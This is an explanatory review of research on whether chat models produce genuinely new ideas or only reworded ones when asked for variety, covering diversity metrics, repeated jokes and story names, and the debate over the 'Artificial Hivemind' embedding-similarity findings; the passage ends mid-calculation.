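# Do Chat Models Produce New Ideas or Only New Wordings When Prompted for Variety?

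## What is the difference between a new wording and a new idea?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

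Each reply depends on random draws, so the same prompt can produce a different reply every time. How much the replies differ depends partly on a setting called temperature. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is about to tell a joke, with a 98% chance of choosing "scarecrow" as the subject and a 2% chance of choosing "bicycle". At a temperature of 1, those probabilities don't change. At 2, they become 87.5% and 12.5%, and near 0, the model chooses "scarecrow" almost every time. Temperature also affects trivial choices, such as "prize" or "award", so raising it brings new wording along with any new subjects, and raising it too far produces nonsense.

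Prompts such as "tell me a joke" and "name a famous physicist" have many good answers. In mode collapse, a model gives mostly the same few. To counter this, a user can write a diversity prompt, which explicitly asks for something varied, original, unusual or random. Repeated answers to a plain "tell me a joke" show what the model does by default, but not what effect a diversity prompt would have.

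### Words, meanings and ideas

Suppose someone asks a chat model for a joke in ten separate conversations and gets ten different texts. One is "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." Another is "A scarecrow got promoted this week. His boss called him outstanding in his field." Six more retell the same pun. The ninth is "Why did the bicycle fall over? Because it was two-tired," and the tenth is about a skeleton with no guts. A search for exact duplicates would find none, even though the ten texts contain only three distinct jokes.

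The simplest way to compare two texts is to count what they share in words, or in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If $G_n(a)$ is the set of n-grams in text $a$, then

$$\text{overlap}_n(a,b)=\frac{|G_n(a)\cap G_n(b)|}{|G_n(a)\cup G_n(b)|}$$

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines the "vocabulary diversity" of a pair of responses as one minus this overlap for single words (n = 1). The two scarecrow jokes above share 5 of their 22 different words, an overlap of 0.23. The award joke and the bicycle joke share 5 of 19 ("why", "did", "the", "because", "was"), an overlap of 0.26, so by this measure the new joke is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. With two-word runs, the paraphrase is slightly closer, sharing 3 of 23 against 2 of 20 for the new joke. These counts measure surface diversity, which is variation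 in wording, format or notation, regardless of content.

Embeddings are an attempt to get past the wording. An embedding model is a second model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector $e$, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $n$ answers, the mean embedding similarity is the average over all pairs:

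$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Ten jokes make 45 pairs. In 28 pairs both are scarecrow jokes, and in the other 17 the jokes differ. If same-joke pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.9 and different-joke pairs 0.7 (invented figures), the mean would be about 0.82. Ten loose retellings of a single joke would have the same mean if each pair scored about 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise this ambiguity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* as an objection to treating the average as a measure of ideas. A shared topic and a shared format also raise the cosine similarity, and researchers have to test the usual measures against human judgment to learn how far to trust them.

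The third level is the idea itself, meaning the content that matters for the task, and variation at this level is idea-level diversity. Identifying it requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark for variety in model answers, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story with an identical plot and new character names fails that test. For Jain and colleagues, the content that matters depends on the request. Two solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, even though the final answer must stay the same. Two replies to "name one Spanish-speaking country" differ only if they name different countries.

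### Counting the ideas

A person or a model first sorts the answers into ideas. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of answers that express idea $i$. The modal share is the largest of these fractions, $\max_i p_i$. For the ten jokes, the fractions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the modal share is 80%.

The effective number of ideas takes in the whole distribution:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

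The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. For the jokes it is 0.64. The ten answers contain three ideas, but their spread is equivalent to that of $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9, equally common ideas.

A bare count of ideas ignores how common each one is, as Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) point out in *What and Whose Knowledge?* Entropy accounts for this, but its logarithmic scale makes scores awkward to compare. They therefore use the exponential of entropy, a formula borrowed from ecologists counting species. K equally common ideas give a score of exactly K, and a score twice as high means twice the effective variety.

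The effective number should be reported with the modal share, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, because two sets with similar effective numbers can differ noticeably in how often they repeat the most common joke. Five scarecrow jokes and five bicycle jokes would give an effective number of 2.0, almost the same as the 1.9 above, but a modal share of 50% instead of 80%.

Entropy can also split total variety into wording and ideas. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) similarly separates uncertainty over meaning from uncertainty over how to phrase an answer. Ten different texts have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, of which 0.64 comes from which joke it is and 1.66 from how the joke is worded. In effective numbers, 10 texts = 1.9 ideas × 5.3 wordings per idea. A prompt could make the output look much more varied by doubling the wordings per idea while the effective number of ideas stayed the same.

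Coverage concerns something else: how much of the acceptable territory the answers reach. If $A$ is the set of valid answers and $A'$ the set that the model gave, coverage is

$$\frac{|A\cap A'|}{|A|}$$

which is how Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe the portion of the valid answers that a system exposes. Only valid answers count, so nonsense from a high temperature earns nothing (an entropy would treat each piece of nonsense as a fresh idea unless someone filtered it out first). The calculation is easy when the list is closed. *SimpleStrat* (2024), for instance, poses the request "Name one Great Lake in the United States" 100 times. There are five lakes, so a model that names three of them has a coverage of 60%, however lopsided the shares.

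Open-ended requests, such as asking for a joke, have no complete list of possible answers, so Kirsten and colleagues group answers into classes, such as themes or proof strategies, and count how many classes appear. *NOVELTYBENCH* uses a similar count, distinct<sub>k</sub>, which is the number of different classes among k answers, so distinct<sub>10</sub> for the jokes is 3. If an editor listed 50 acceptable puns, including these three, coverage would be 6%.

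All of these numbers depend on how many answers the researcher collected, since rare ideas take time to turn up. Wright and colleagues deal with this through a statistic that, confusingly, is also called coverage. It estimates how much of the model's own distribution the sample has reached, working from the number of ideas that appeared exactly once or exactly twice:

$$V=1-\frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\big(2f_2+(n-1)\,f_1\big)}$$

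where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are those two numbers and $n$ is the sample size. Two of the three jokes appeared once and none appeared twice, so the estimate is 80%, and roughly one further joke in five should be new. Wright and colleagues cut their samples down to the same estimated level before comparing models. Coverage in the first sense can be tiny while coverage in the second is nearly complete: a model with three jokes in total would soon reach 100% of its own distribution and never get past 6% of the editor's list.

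### Ten conversations or one list

The ten jokes came from ten separate conversations. The model starts afresh in each one, so no answer can influence another. This method, called independent sampling, estimates how often the model produces each idea by default. The ten answers are roughly what ten different users would get.

Asking for ten jokes in one reply differs from asking for one joke in each of ten separate conversations, because the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. A model that tells the scarecrow joke in 80% of separate conversations might well write a list of ten different jokes. If every user who asks for such a list gets the same ten, each reply has an effective number of ten, but a second user receives nothing that the first did not. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for output variation, calls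 variety across repeated answers "inter-response diversity" and variety inside one answer "intra-response pluralism".

So a good list is evidence that the model can produce the other jokes, but not of how often it would produce them when asked for just one. Which matters depends on the use. Someone choosing a slogan from a list of twenty cares about the list. If a thousand people each ask for one short story and send it to the same magazine, the editor sees independent samples, so what matters is how often the model produces each idea.

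In one intermediate setup, a user asks for a different answer in the same conversation, with the earlier answers still in view. *NOVELTYBENCH* includes this as "in-context regeneration". Kirsten and colleagues distinguish between such protocols and call the variety that ordinary prompting brings out "accessible diversity". A model asked for one metaphor may also reply with several, and the count then depends on whether the researcher includes every metaphor or only replies that settle on one.

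### Two lighthouse stories

Everything above assumed that sorting answers into ideas is unproblematic. For puns it nearly is. Stories are harder.

In one story, told solemnly, an old keeper named Elias ignores an order to shut down his lighthouse, keeps the lamp burning through a storm, and finds his estranged son aboard the ship he has saved. In another, a comedy written as a series of emails to head office, a young engineer named Mara ignores instructions to switch off an automated lighthouse. A ferry finds its way through the fog, and the sister she has not spoken to for years steps off it.

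Judged by plot, the two stories share one idea: somebody disobeys an order, the light saves a vessel, and a lost relative comes ashore. But Jain and colleagues list tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure among the creative elements that can make two pieces of writing different, and the stories differ widely in most of those. A broader category, such as "someone alone in a lighthouse faces bad weather", would also include most other lighthouse stories.

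Suppose there are ten stories, five close to the first and five close to the second. They have a modal share of 100% and an effective number of 1 when sorted by plot, but 50% and 2 when sorted by tone and form. Splitting an idea into smaller ones can never lower the effective number or raise the modal share, so a finer division makes any model look at least as varied as before. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their own sorting of metaphors for time depends on this choice, since someone using broader categories could merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river".

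The number of distinct answers also depends on how they are grouped. People and models usually judge answers in pairs, and those judgments can be inconsistent. Story A may seem the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C seem different. Jain and colleagues link every pair judged the same and count the connected groups, which puts all three stories in one class. *NOVELTYBENCH* compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing class, so if A and B already share a class, C joins them only if B is the one chosen.

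An effective number therefore means little unless the reader knows how the outputs were divided. Comparisons are more reliable if the researcher divides both sets of outputs the same way, but the choice of division can still determine the result. A diversity prompt that makes solemn stories comic without changing their plots succeeds if the stories are divided by tone but fails if they are divided by plot.

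### Lost or suppressed

When a chat model keeps producing the scarecrow joke, post-training may have removed its other jokes or only made them unlikely. A capability is lost if the model can no longer produce the output with any prompt or any feasible amount of sampling, and suppressed if the model still can but rarely does so by default. These are the ends of a scale, because "rarely" has no lower limit. A joke with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten samples and a 63% chance in a thousand. At 1 in a billion, no ordinary user could expect to see the joke, though the model can in principle still produce it.

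Suppression is the easier of the two to establish. One clear appearance of the missing joke is enough, whether it comes from a reworded prompt, a list or a long run of samples, as long as the prompt did not supply the joke. "Tell me a joke about a bicycle with tired wheels" supplies most of it, so a more general request, such as one for a pun about transport, is a fairer test.

Sampling can make it more plausible that a chat model has lost an idea, but it can't prove it. If a joke fails to appear in 1,000 independent samples, its probability under that prompt is very likely below 0.3%, but this result doesn't apply to other prompts. A good case that the joke was lost would need a base model that produces it at a measurable rate, and a chat model made from that base model that never does, across many kinds of prompts and a great many samples. Without the base model's results, we couldn't rule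 out that the model never had the joke.

Another kind of test changes the model itself. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace some of a chat model's layers (successive blocks of computation) with the corresponding layers of its base model. If variety returned after such a swap, it would suggest that the rest of the network can still use the restored layers to produce variety. It would not settle whether the unaltered chat model could do so, because the swap undoes post-training's changes to those layers.

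## How often do chat models repeat the same plots, names and jokes by default?

ChatGPT told the same scarecrow joke over and over. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times in January 2023, each time in a new conversation. They rotated through ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and collected 1,008 jokes because one wording sometimes produced several at once.

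Jentzsch and Kersting removed exact duplicates from their sample of ChatGPT's jokes, which left 348 texts. Removing opening lines such as "How about this one" and stray formatting reduced these to 128. They then grouped different tellings of the same pun and found that 25 puns accounted for about 90% of the original sample. The four most common, which made up half the sample, were about a scarecrow (140 tellings), a tomato that blushes at the salad dressing (122), a maths book with too many problems (121) and atoms that make up everything (119).

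That gives a modal share of 14%. The published counts for the top 25 puns give an effective number of about 15 ideas, which would rise to only about 23 if every remaining joke were new. But about half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of the top 25. In one, a man puts his money in a blender "to make time fly", which joins the halves of two puns and makes no sense.

The measured repetition rate depends on how similar two jokes must be to count as the same. Jentzsch and Kersting counted separate jokes about a cookie, a banana, a computer with a virus and a computer with a byte, all of which go to the doctor. Grouped as one idea, these jokes were told 124 times, which would rank second. An even broader grouping, by format, would put all but one of the 1,008 jokes together, because they share the same question-and-answer structure.

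All 25 puns were already on the web in the same words, so ChatGPT was mostly repeating existing jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people also repeat jokes. People converge on the same joke when they write their own, too. *Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?* (Amir, 2025) cites a 2015 analysis of a *New Yorker* caption contest with a cartoon of a cross between a car and a wolf, in which 1,096 entrants (17%) independently made a joke about a "hybrid". That is a larger share than the scarecrow's 14%, but the comparison is loose because "hybrid" covers many captions with different structures, and a cartoon limits the possible jokes far more than "tell me a joke" does. A proper human baseline would need a thousand people to answer ChatGPT's prompt, and there doesn't seem to be one.

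### Have the jokes changed since 2023?

There doesn't seem to be a count on this scale for the models of 2025 and 2026 either, only small samples in which the old puns keep turning up. In an informal test described in the forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all responded to "Tell me a funny joke" with the joke about atoms. When the tester asked each for five more, only one joke came from more than one model. In a similar test described in Axios' *AI asks* (2025), five chatbots gave overlapping answers when asked for the funniest joke they knew.

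*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to the same request from a model trained on example answers in the standard way. Three are the atoms joke, four are about a chicken at a séance, and one is about a chicken crossing a playground, so eight of the ten use puns from the 2023 list. The sample dad jokes in *Creative Priming* (2026) include the scarecrow joke and one about a skeleton with no guts. In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes from ordinary prompting methods cluster around skeletons, atoms, and a snail that walks into a car dealership, though the snail wasn't among the 25.

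These examples don't establish how often chat models repeat themselves. Three of the papers propose ways to increase variety, and they include examples partly to illustrate the problem. The samples make it likely that the repetition continued after the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but they can't show whether it has become more or less severe.

Agreement between models from different companies might reflect similar preferences in jokes as well as shared training text. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models chose punchlines in 9,894 rounds of the party game *Cards Against Humanity* and agreed with each other substantially more than with human players. But part of this agreement came from a bias towards cards in certain positions, and choosing a punchline from a list is a different task from writing one.

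### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. They gave each model five prompts, repeating each prompt 1,000 times. All five were versions of "Write a story" with small changes, such as adding "please" or replacing "write" with "tell", and they set no other constraints.

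Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno checked that each extracted phrase appeared in the story, split the phrases into words, and kept the 663 words that at least half of the models had used. They then used changepoint analysis, which looks for places where a curve changes abruptly, to separate a small core of very common words from the rest.

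At least one of the 11 core words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. Three of the words are names: Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). The other six are clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, which each appear in 1.9% to 6.6% of stories.

Hamilton and Mimno also counted these words in 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 235 of them, less than 0.1%. The counts for all 11 words add up to 3,890, so at most 1.4% of the human stories contain any of these words.

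The gap is very large, but the comparison favours the humans in two ways. Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in the models' stories, so the words were bound to cover a lot of those stories. A fairer test would also find the 11 most common names, places and jobs in the human stories and see how many of those stories they cover. The Reddit authors were also responding to thousands of different prompts, many of which would have ruled out a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno also consulted published novels, where "Elias" is about 900 times rarer than in the generated stories, but the novelists weren't responding to a bare request to "write a story" either.

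Combinations of words are better evidence of a shared plot than single words, since two stories set in lighthouses can have nothing else in common. Hamilton and Mimno extended the core to 61 words, and 49.1% of the stories contain a name, a profession and a location from that longer list. Among Claude's stories, 56% have the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The secret may differ from story to story, but the lighthouse is probably more than a passing mention.

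Hamilton and Mimno describe the core words as varying little between models. Their own breakdown supports this for the lighthouse but not for the names. These are the rates per million words of generated story:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
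| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

In Gemini's stories, about one word in 93 is "Elias". Claude hardly uses any of the three names. The 26.5% for Elias therefore averages one model that uses the name very often with others that use it much less. The pooled percentages understate how much repetition of names someone would see if they always wrote with the same model, and overstate it for someone who switches between models.

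All four models are small because Hamilton and Mimno wanted more stories for their budget. They report that larger models in the same families write similar stories, but give no figures. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this, having tested twenty models on *NOVELTYBENCH* and found that larger models in a family tended to give less varied answers.

### Names that spread

Other counts of names show similar concentration. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most repetitive models give their most common name to between 30 and 75 characters per 200 stories. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites a test by Voss in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked in 100 separate requests to name a software developer. It chose Marcus Chen every time, though the requests were for a name and not a story.

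Because separate users get the same default names, those names accumulate in books and online. *The Ghost Couple* also cites a count of at least 62 books on Amazon linked to Elara Voss, a name with no presence before language models. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes a similar spread of Elias Thorne through self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. According to the software engineer Daniel May, people weren't searching Google for that name until late 2025.

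Names are easy to count but are a poor guide to whether ideas repeat. Giving every Elias a different name would remove the repetition from these statistics without changing any plot, and two quite different stories can both have a hero called Elias.

### Where the lighthouses come from

OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the words. The words weren't common in the novels or in the web text used to train the base model, even when a classifier restricted the search to fiction. "Elara" occurs 1.2 times per million words in the web fiction.

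The 11 words were more common in the post-training data, but only about 3.8% of its 78,958 stories contain any of them. Three quarters of all the stories are derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The share containing any of the words rises with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% in the example answers that OLMo learned to imitate, to 8.0% in the preferred answers from pairs of better and worse ones, to 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning.

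OLMo's output goes well beyond any of these. "Elara" occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories and 6,626 times per million in OLMo's own, about 60 times as often. "Lighthouse" occurs about 190 times as often. So the model isn't simply reproducing the mix of stories it was trained on.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories, and that the lighthouse remains as a safe default. They leave the question to future work.

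A more mundane possibility is that answers to a bare "write a story" are a small subset of the data with far more lighthouses in it. Many of the stories are fan fiction about particular cartoons or video games, which suggests that users had asked for something specific, and Hamilton and Mimno don't report a separate rate for the bare prompt. Retraining OLMo without the roughly 3,000 stories would show whether those stories are responsible, but the result would only apply directly to OLMo, because the other three companies' training data isn't public.

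### From shared words to shared plots

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, looked for repeated events instead of repeated words. One example uses a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man late for his train asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening and sampled 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's ending. The wording varied, but the policeman was nearly always helpful. He directs the man to the second left in 50 continuations and to the second right in 18, and a bakery serves as a landmark in 16.

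To measure this, they cut a story into short segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, they give a model everything up to that point and have it write 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains an event similar to one in a later segment of the original, ignoring details such as names, objects and dates. If $p_{i,j}$ is the fraction of continuations written after segment $j$ that contain the events of segment $i$, then the segment's uniqueness score is

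$$SG_i=-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j},\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

"SG" stands for *sui generis*, "of its own kind". Because λ is below 1, an echo counts for more when the model had been given less of the story and so had less context pointing to that event.

If half of the continuations contain the event at every cut, the score is 0.7. If 1 in 20 does, it is 3.0. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and segments that were never echoed have a score of 13.82 in the published example, the same as for a rate of one in a million. Going from 1 in 20 to none therefore raises the score by almost 11 points, so average scores depend heavily on how many segments had no echo.

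Xu and colleagues applied the score to stories written from 50 Reddit prompts and from the openings of 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. Human-written stories scored significantly higher than those of both GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, with a gap of more than 6 points for LLaMA-3. The overlap also extended across models. When GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the Wikipedia stories and 1.6 on the Reddit ones, so much of what LLaMA-3 had written also turned up in GPT-4's versions. (The Artificial Hivemind paper makes a broader claim of agreement between models.)

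Two checks on small samples suggest that the score, unlike word counts, follows plot more than wording. When Xu and colleagues had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human stories, the uniqueness score fell by 4% on average, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the exact words are to a model, fell by 15%. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgments correlated at 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity.

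The human comparison is indirect because Xu and colleagues compared each human story only with continuations by a model, not with other people's stories from the same prompt. A high score means that the model didn't produce what the human wrote. If every Reddit author had written the same twist and no model had, the human stories would still have scored as highly unique.

### Are people any more varied?

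In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human and model stories. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with several human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts, including large models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In each comparison, a judge saw a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference.

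When the same model had written the reference and just one of the two candidates, the judge chose that candidate between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the models. If authorship made no difference, the figure would be 50%. When the reference and one candidate were both by humans, the judge chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another human's. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as convergence on a kind of average narrative, which is fairly close to many individual human stories, while the human stories are far from each other.

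These judgments came from an automated method that extracted themes, actions and outcomes from each story and compared their embeddings. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a test set of 100 comparisons. The annotators' choices showed the same pattern, but only 11 of the 100 comparisons paired a human-written reference story with one human and one model candidate. The human stories were by different people, whereas each model's stories came from one source. This is the right comparison for an editor who receives stories from a thousand people using one chatbot, but it doesn't show that a single human writer, asked for the same story repeatedly, would be more varied than Claude.

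Apart from one follow-up experiment, none of these researchers asked for variety in the stories or jokes they counted, so the high rates of repetition show what models do by default, not how they respond to requests for variety. In that follow-up, Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to each other, but they mostly remained closer to each other than to other models' stories. As a group, the models' stories were still much more alike than the human ones.

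## Can the usual measures tell a new idea from a paraphrase?

Counting lighthouses or retold puns works for only one kind of request at a time. Researchers often use embedding similarity to compare dozens of models on a hundred unrelated requests. A computer can calculate it for millions of pairs of answers without anyone deciding what counts as an idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used it to argue that chat models repeat both themselves and each other. That argument depends on whether high similarity means that two answers share an idea.

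### The hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that is also the source of most of OLMo's training stories. They kept short, harmless requests in English and had GPT-4o select the ones with many acceptable answers, which left 26,070. These are ordinary requests that don't ask for variety, and "Name one meaning of life" is typical. They then showed 100 of the prompts to three people each, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended.

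For the main experiment, they chose 100 prompts and sampled 50 separate answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9, which means that at each step the software considers only the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 90% of the probability. This removes some variety by itself. If a model has a 98% chance of choosing a scarecrow for its joke and a 2% chance of choosing a bicycle, the scarecrow alone covers the 90%, so the bicycle never appears.

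Jiang and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to calculate the mean similarity of each model's answers to each prompt. The mean was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across their full list of models, the share was about 70%, ranging from 20% for the tiny Qwen2-0.5B to 92% for Qwen-Max.

Newer models don't seem to do better. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a mean similarity of 0.805. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which applies 25 measures of content and form, reports that between 2024 and 2026 responses from the same model became more similar, while responses from different models did not.

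Similarity between different models was also high. The average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.88 for two answers from GPT-4o, 0.81 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.75 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues describe the agreement between models as the more pronounced of the two effects, but by these averages each of the three models gives answers that are more similar to each other than to the other two models' answers.

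They also tried a test that doesn't depend on a threshold. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a prompt, took the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models wrote them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight.

Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the opposite extreme, in which the models are interchangeable and the 50 answers are like a random draw from the pool. Each model would then have a 12.5% chance of having no answer among the 50, so about 22 of the 25 would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but we don't know what 25 independent writers would score, so it's hard to say whether eight is a lot.

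Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each prompt had. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts where at least one person said more than 20, and 0.837 on the other prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily give more varied answers to more open questions. But the difference could also be small because the similarity score barely responds to the number of ideas.

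### One river

The opening example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models and saw two clusters, a main one around "time is a river" and a secondary one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against two sets of answers. They collected 9,000 metaphors themselves, 50 from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, from 43 models.

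The original plot used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and showed only the first two directions. In the new data, these two hold only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic, so groups that are far apart in another direction can overlap in the plot. Even in a two-dimensional plot, the new time metaphors form about six visible groups.

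Clustering algorithms can use many more of the directions. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three of them on their own 750 time metaphors and found 31, 11 and 14 clusters. On all 2,150 of the original answers, the same three algorithms found 42, 5 and 4. They conclude that there were never just two clusters.

That conclusion is less secure for the original answers than for the new ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues cut the original set to 750 answers to match the size of their own, one algorithm still found at least 16 clusters, but the other two found between one and three. They attribute the low counts to the algorithms merging neighbouring groups. Even if they are right, counts that vary this much for the same vectors aren't much of a guide to the number of ideas.

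Reading the metaphors is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read both sets of answers and record everything each one compared time to, without using embeddings.

| Share of answers | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River, all answers | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or tapestry, all answers | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River, answers with one metaphor | 85.1% | 92.0% |
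| Weaver or tapestry, answers with one metaphor | 3.9% | 0.7% |

There weren't two clusters of ideas, but only because the second was so small. In the original answers, thieves appeared more often than weavers, and both appeared far less often than the river. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly present this as a correction to the *Artificial Hivemind* description, but they don't dispute that the answers were concentrated, and their correction makes the repetition look worse.

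They do argue that the rare metaphors matter. If a chat model already compares time to a glacier or a candle now and then, a different prompt might bring those comparisons out more often, without retraining. But most of the rare metaphors come from a few models that replied to a request for one metaphor with a list of several. In the newer set, five of the 15 models did this, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appear only in such lists. Without the lists, the effective number of comparisons falls from 6.2 to 1.9, and a user who wants just one metaphor will nearly always get a comparison to a river.

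The labels come from a single model, Claude Fable 5. A second copy, which hadn't seen the labels, read 100 answers from each set and agreed about whether a river was present in all 100 from the first set and 98 from the second. Two copies of one model could make the same mistakes, but anyone can check whether a sentence compares time to a river.

It's harder to say whether metaphors that share an image also share an idea. The river metaphors in the newer set make 49 different points about time, such as that no moment can be kept, with an effective number of about 15. Someone who asks for a metaphor probably cares most about the image, but a poet who has already chosen a river might care more about the point.

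Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. In a separate exercise, Claude Fable 5 assigned one idea to each of 100 answers per topic, then did the same with a different sample. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. The average across the 12 topics was 39%. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change and time to 4.9 for nature, but these figures understate the variety because they leave out ideas with fewer than ten answers.

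### How similar are two different ideas?

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different prompts. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 for such pairs, and only about one in 2,000 exceeds 0.8.

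This standard is very easy to beat, because a shared topic and format raise the similarity even when the ideas differ. A stricter comparison would use answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief."

Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among the original answers in two ways. For each of 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labeled 100 answers with one core idea each. For 50 prompts, clustering algorithms grouped the embeddings, and answers in different clusters counted as different ideas. The clustering is partly circular because it relies on the same embeddings that the test is meant to judge. The labels are therefore better evidence, though they cover fewer prompts.

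| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

So a pair of answers can easily exceed 0.8 without sharing an idea. The typical similarity of two different ideas also varies a great deal between prompts. By the AI labels, it was 0.33 for one prompt and 0.81 for another. A single threshold therefore can't work for every prompt. A threshold of 0.8 would miss plenty of repetition on the first prompt and count many different ideas as repeats on the second.

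But different ideas alone can't account for the original result. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. (The 61% comes from a run at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figures with ordinary settings are at least as high.)

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much repetition this implies. Let $q$ be the fraction of same-prompt pairs that share an idea, and suppose that every one of those pairs exceeds 0.8, while 20% of the others do. Then

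$$q+0.20\,(1-q)=0.61$$

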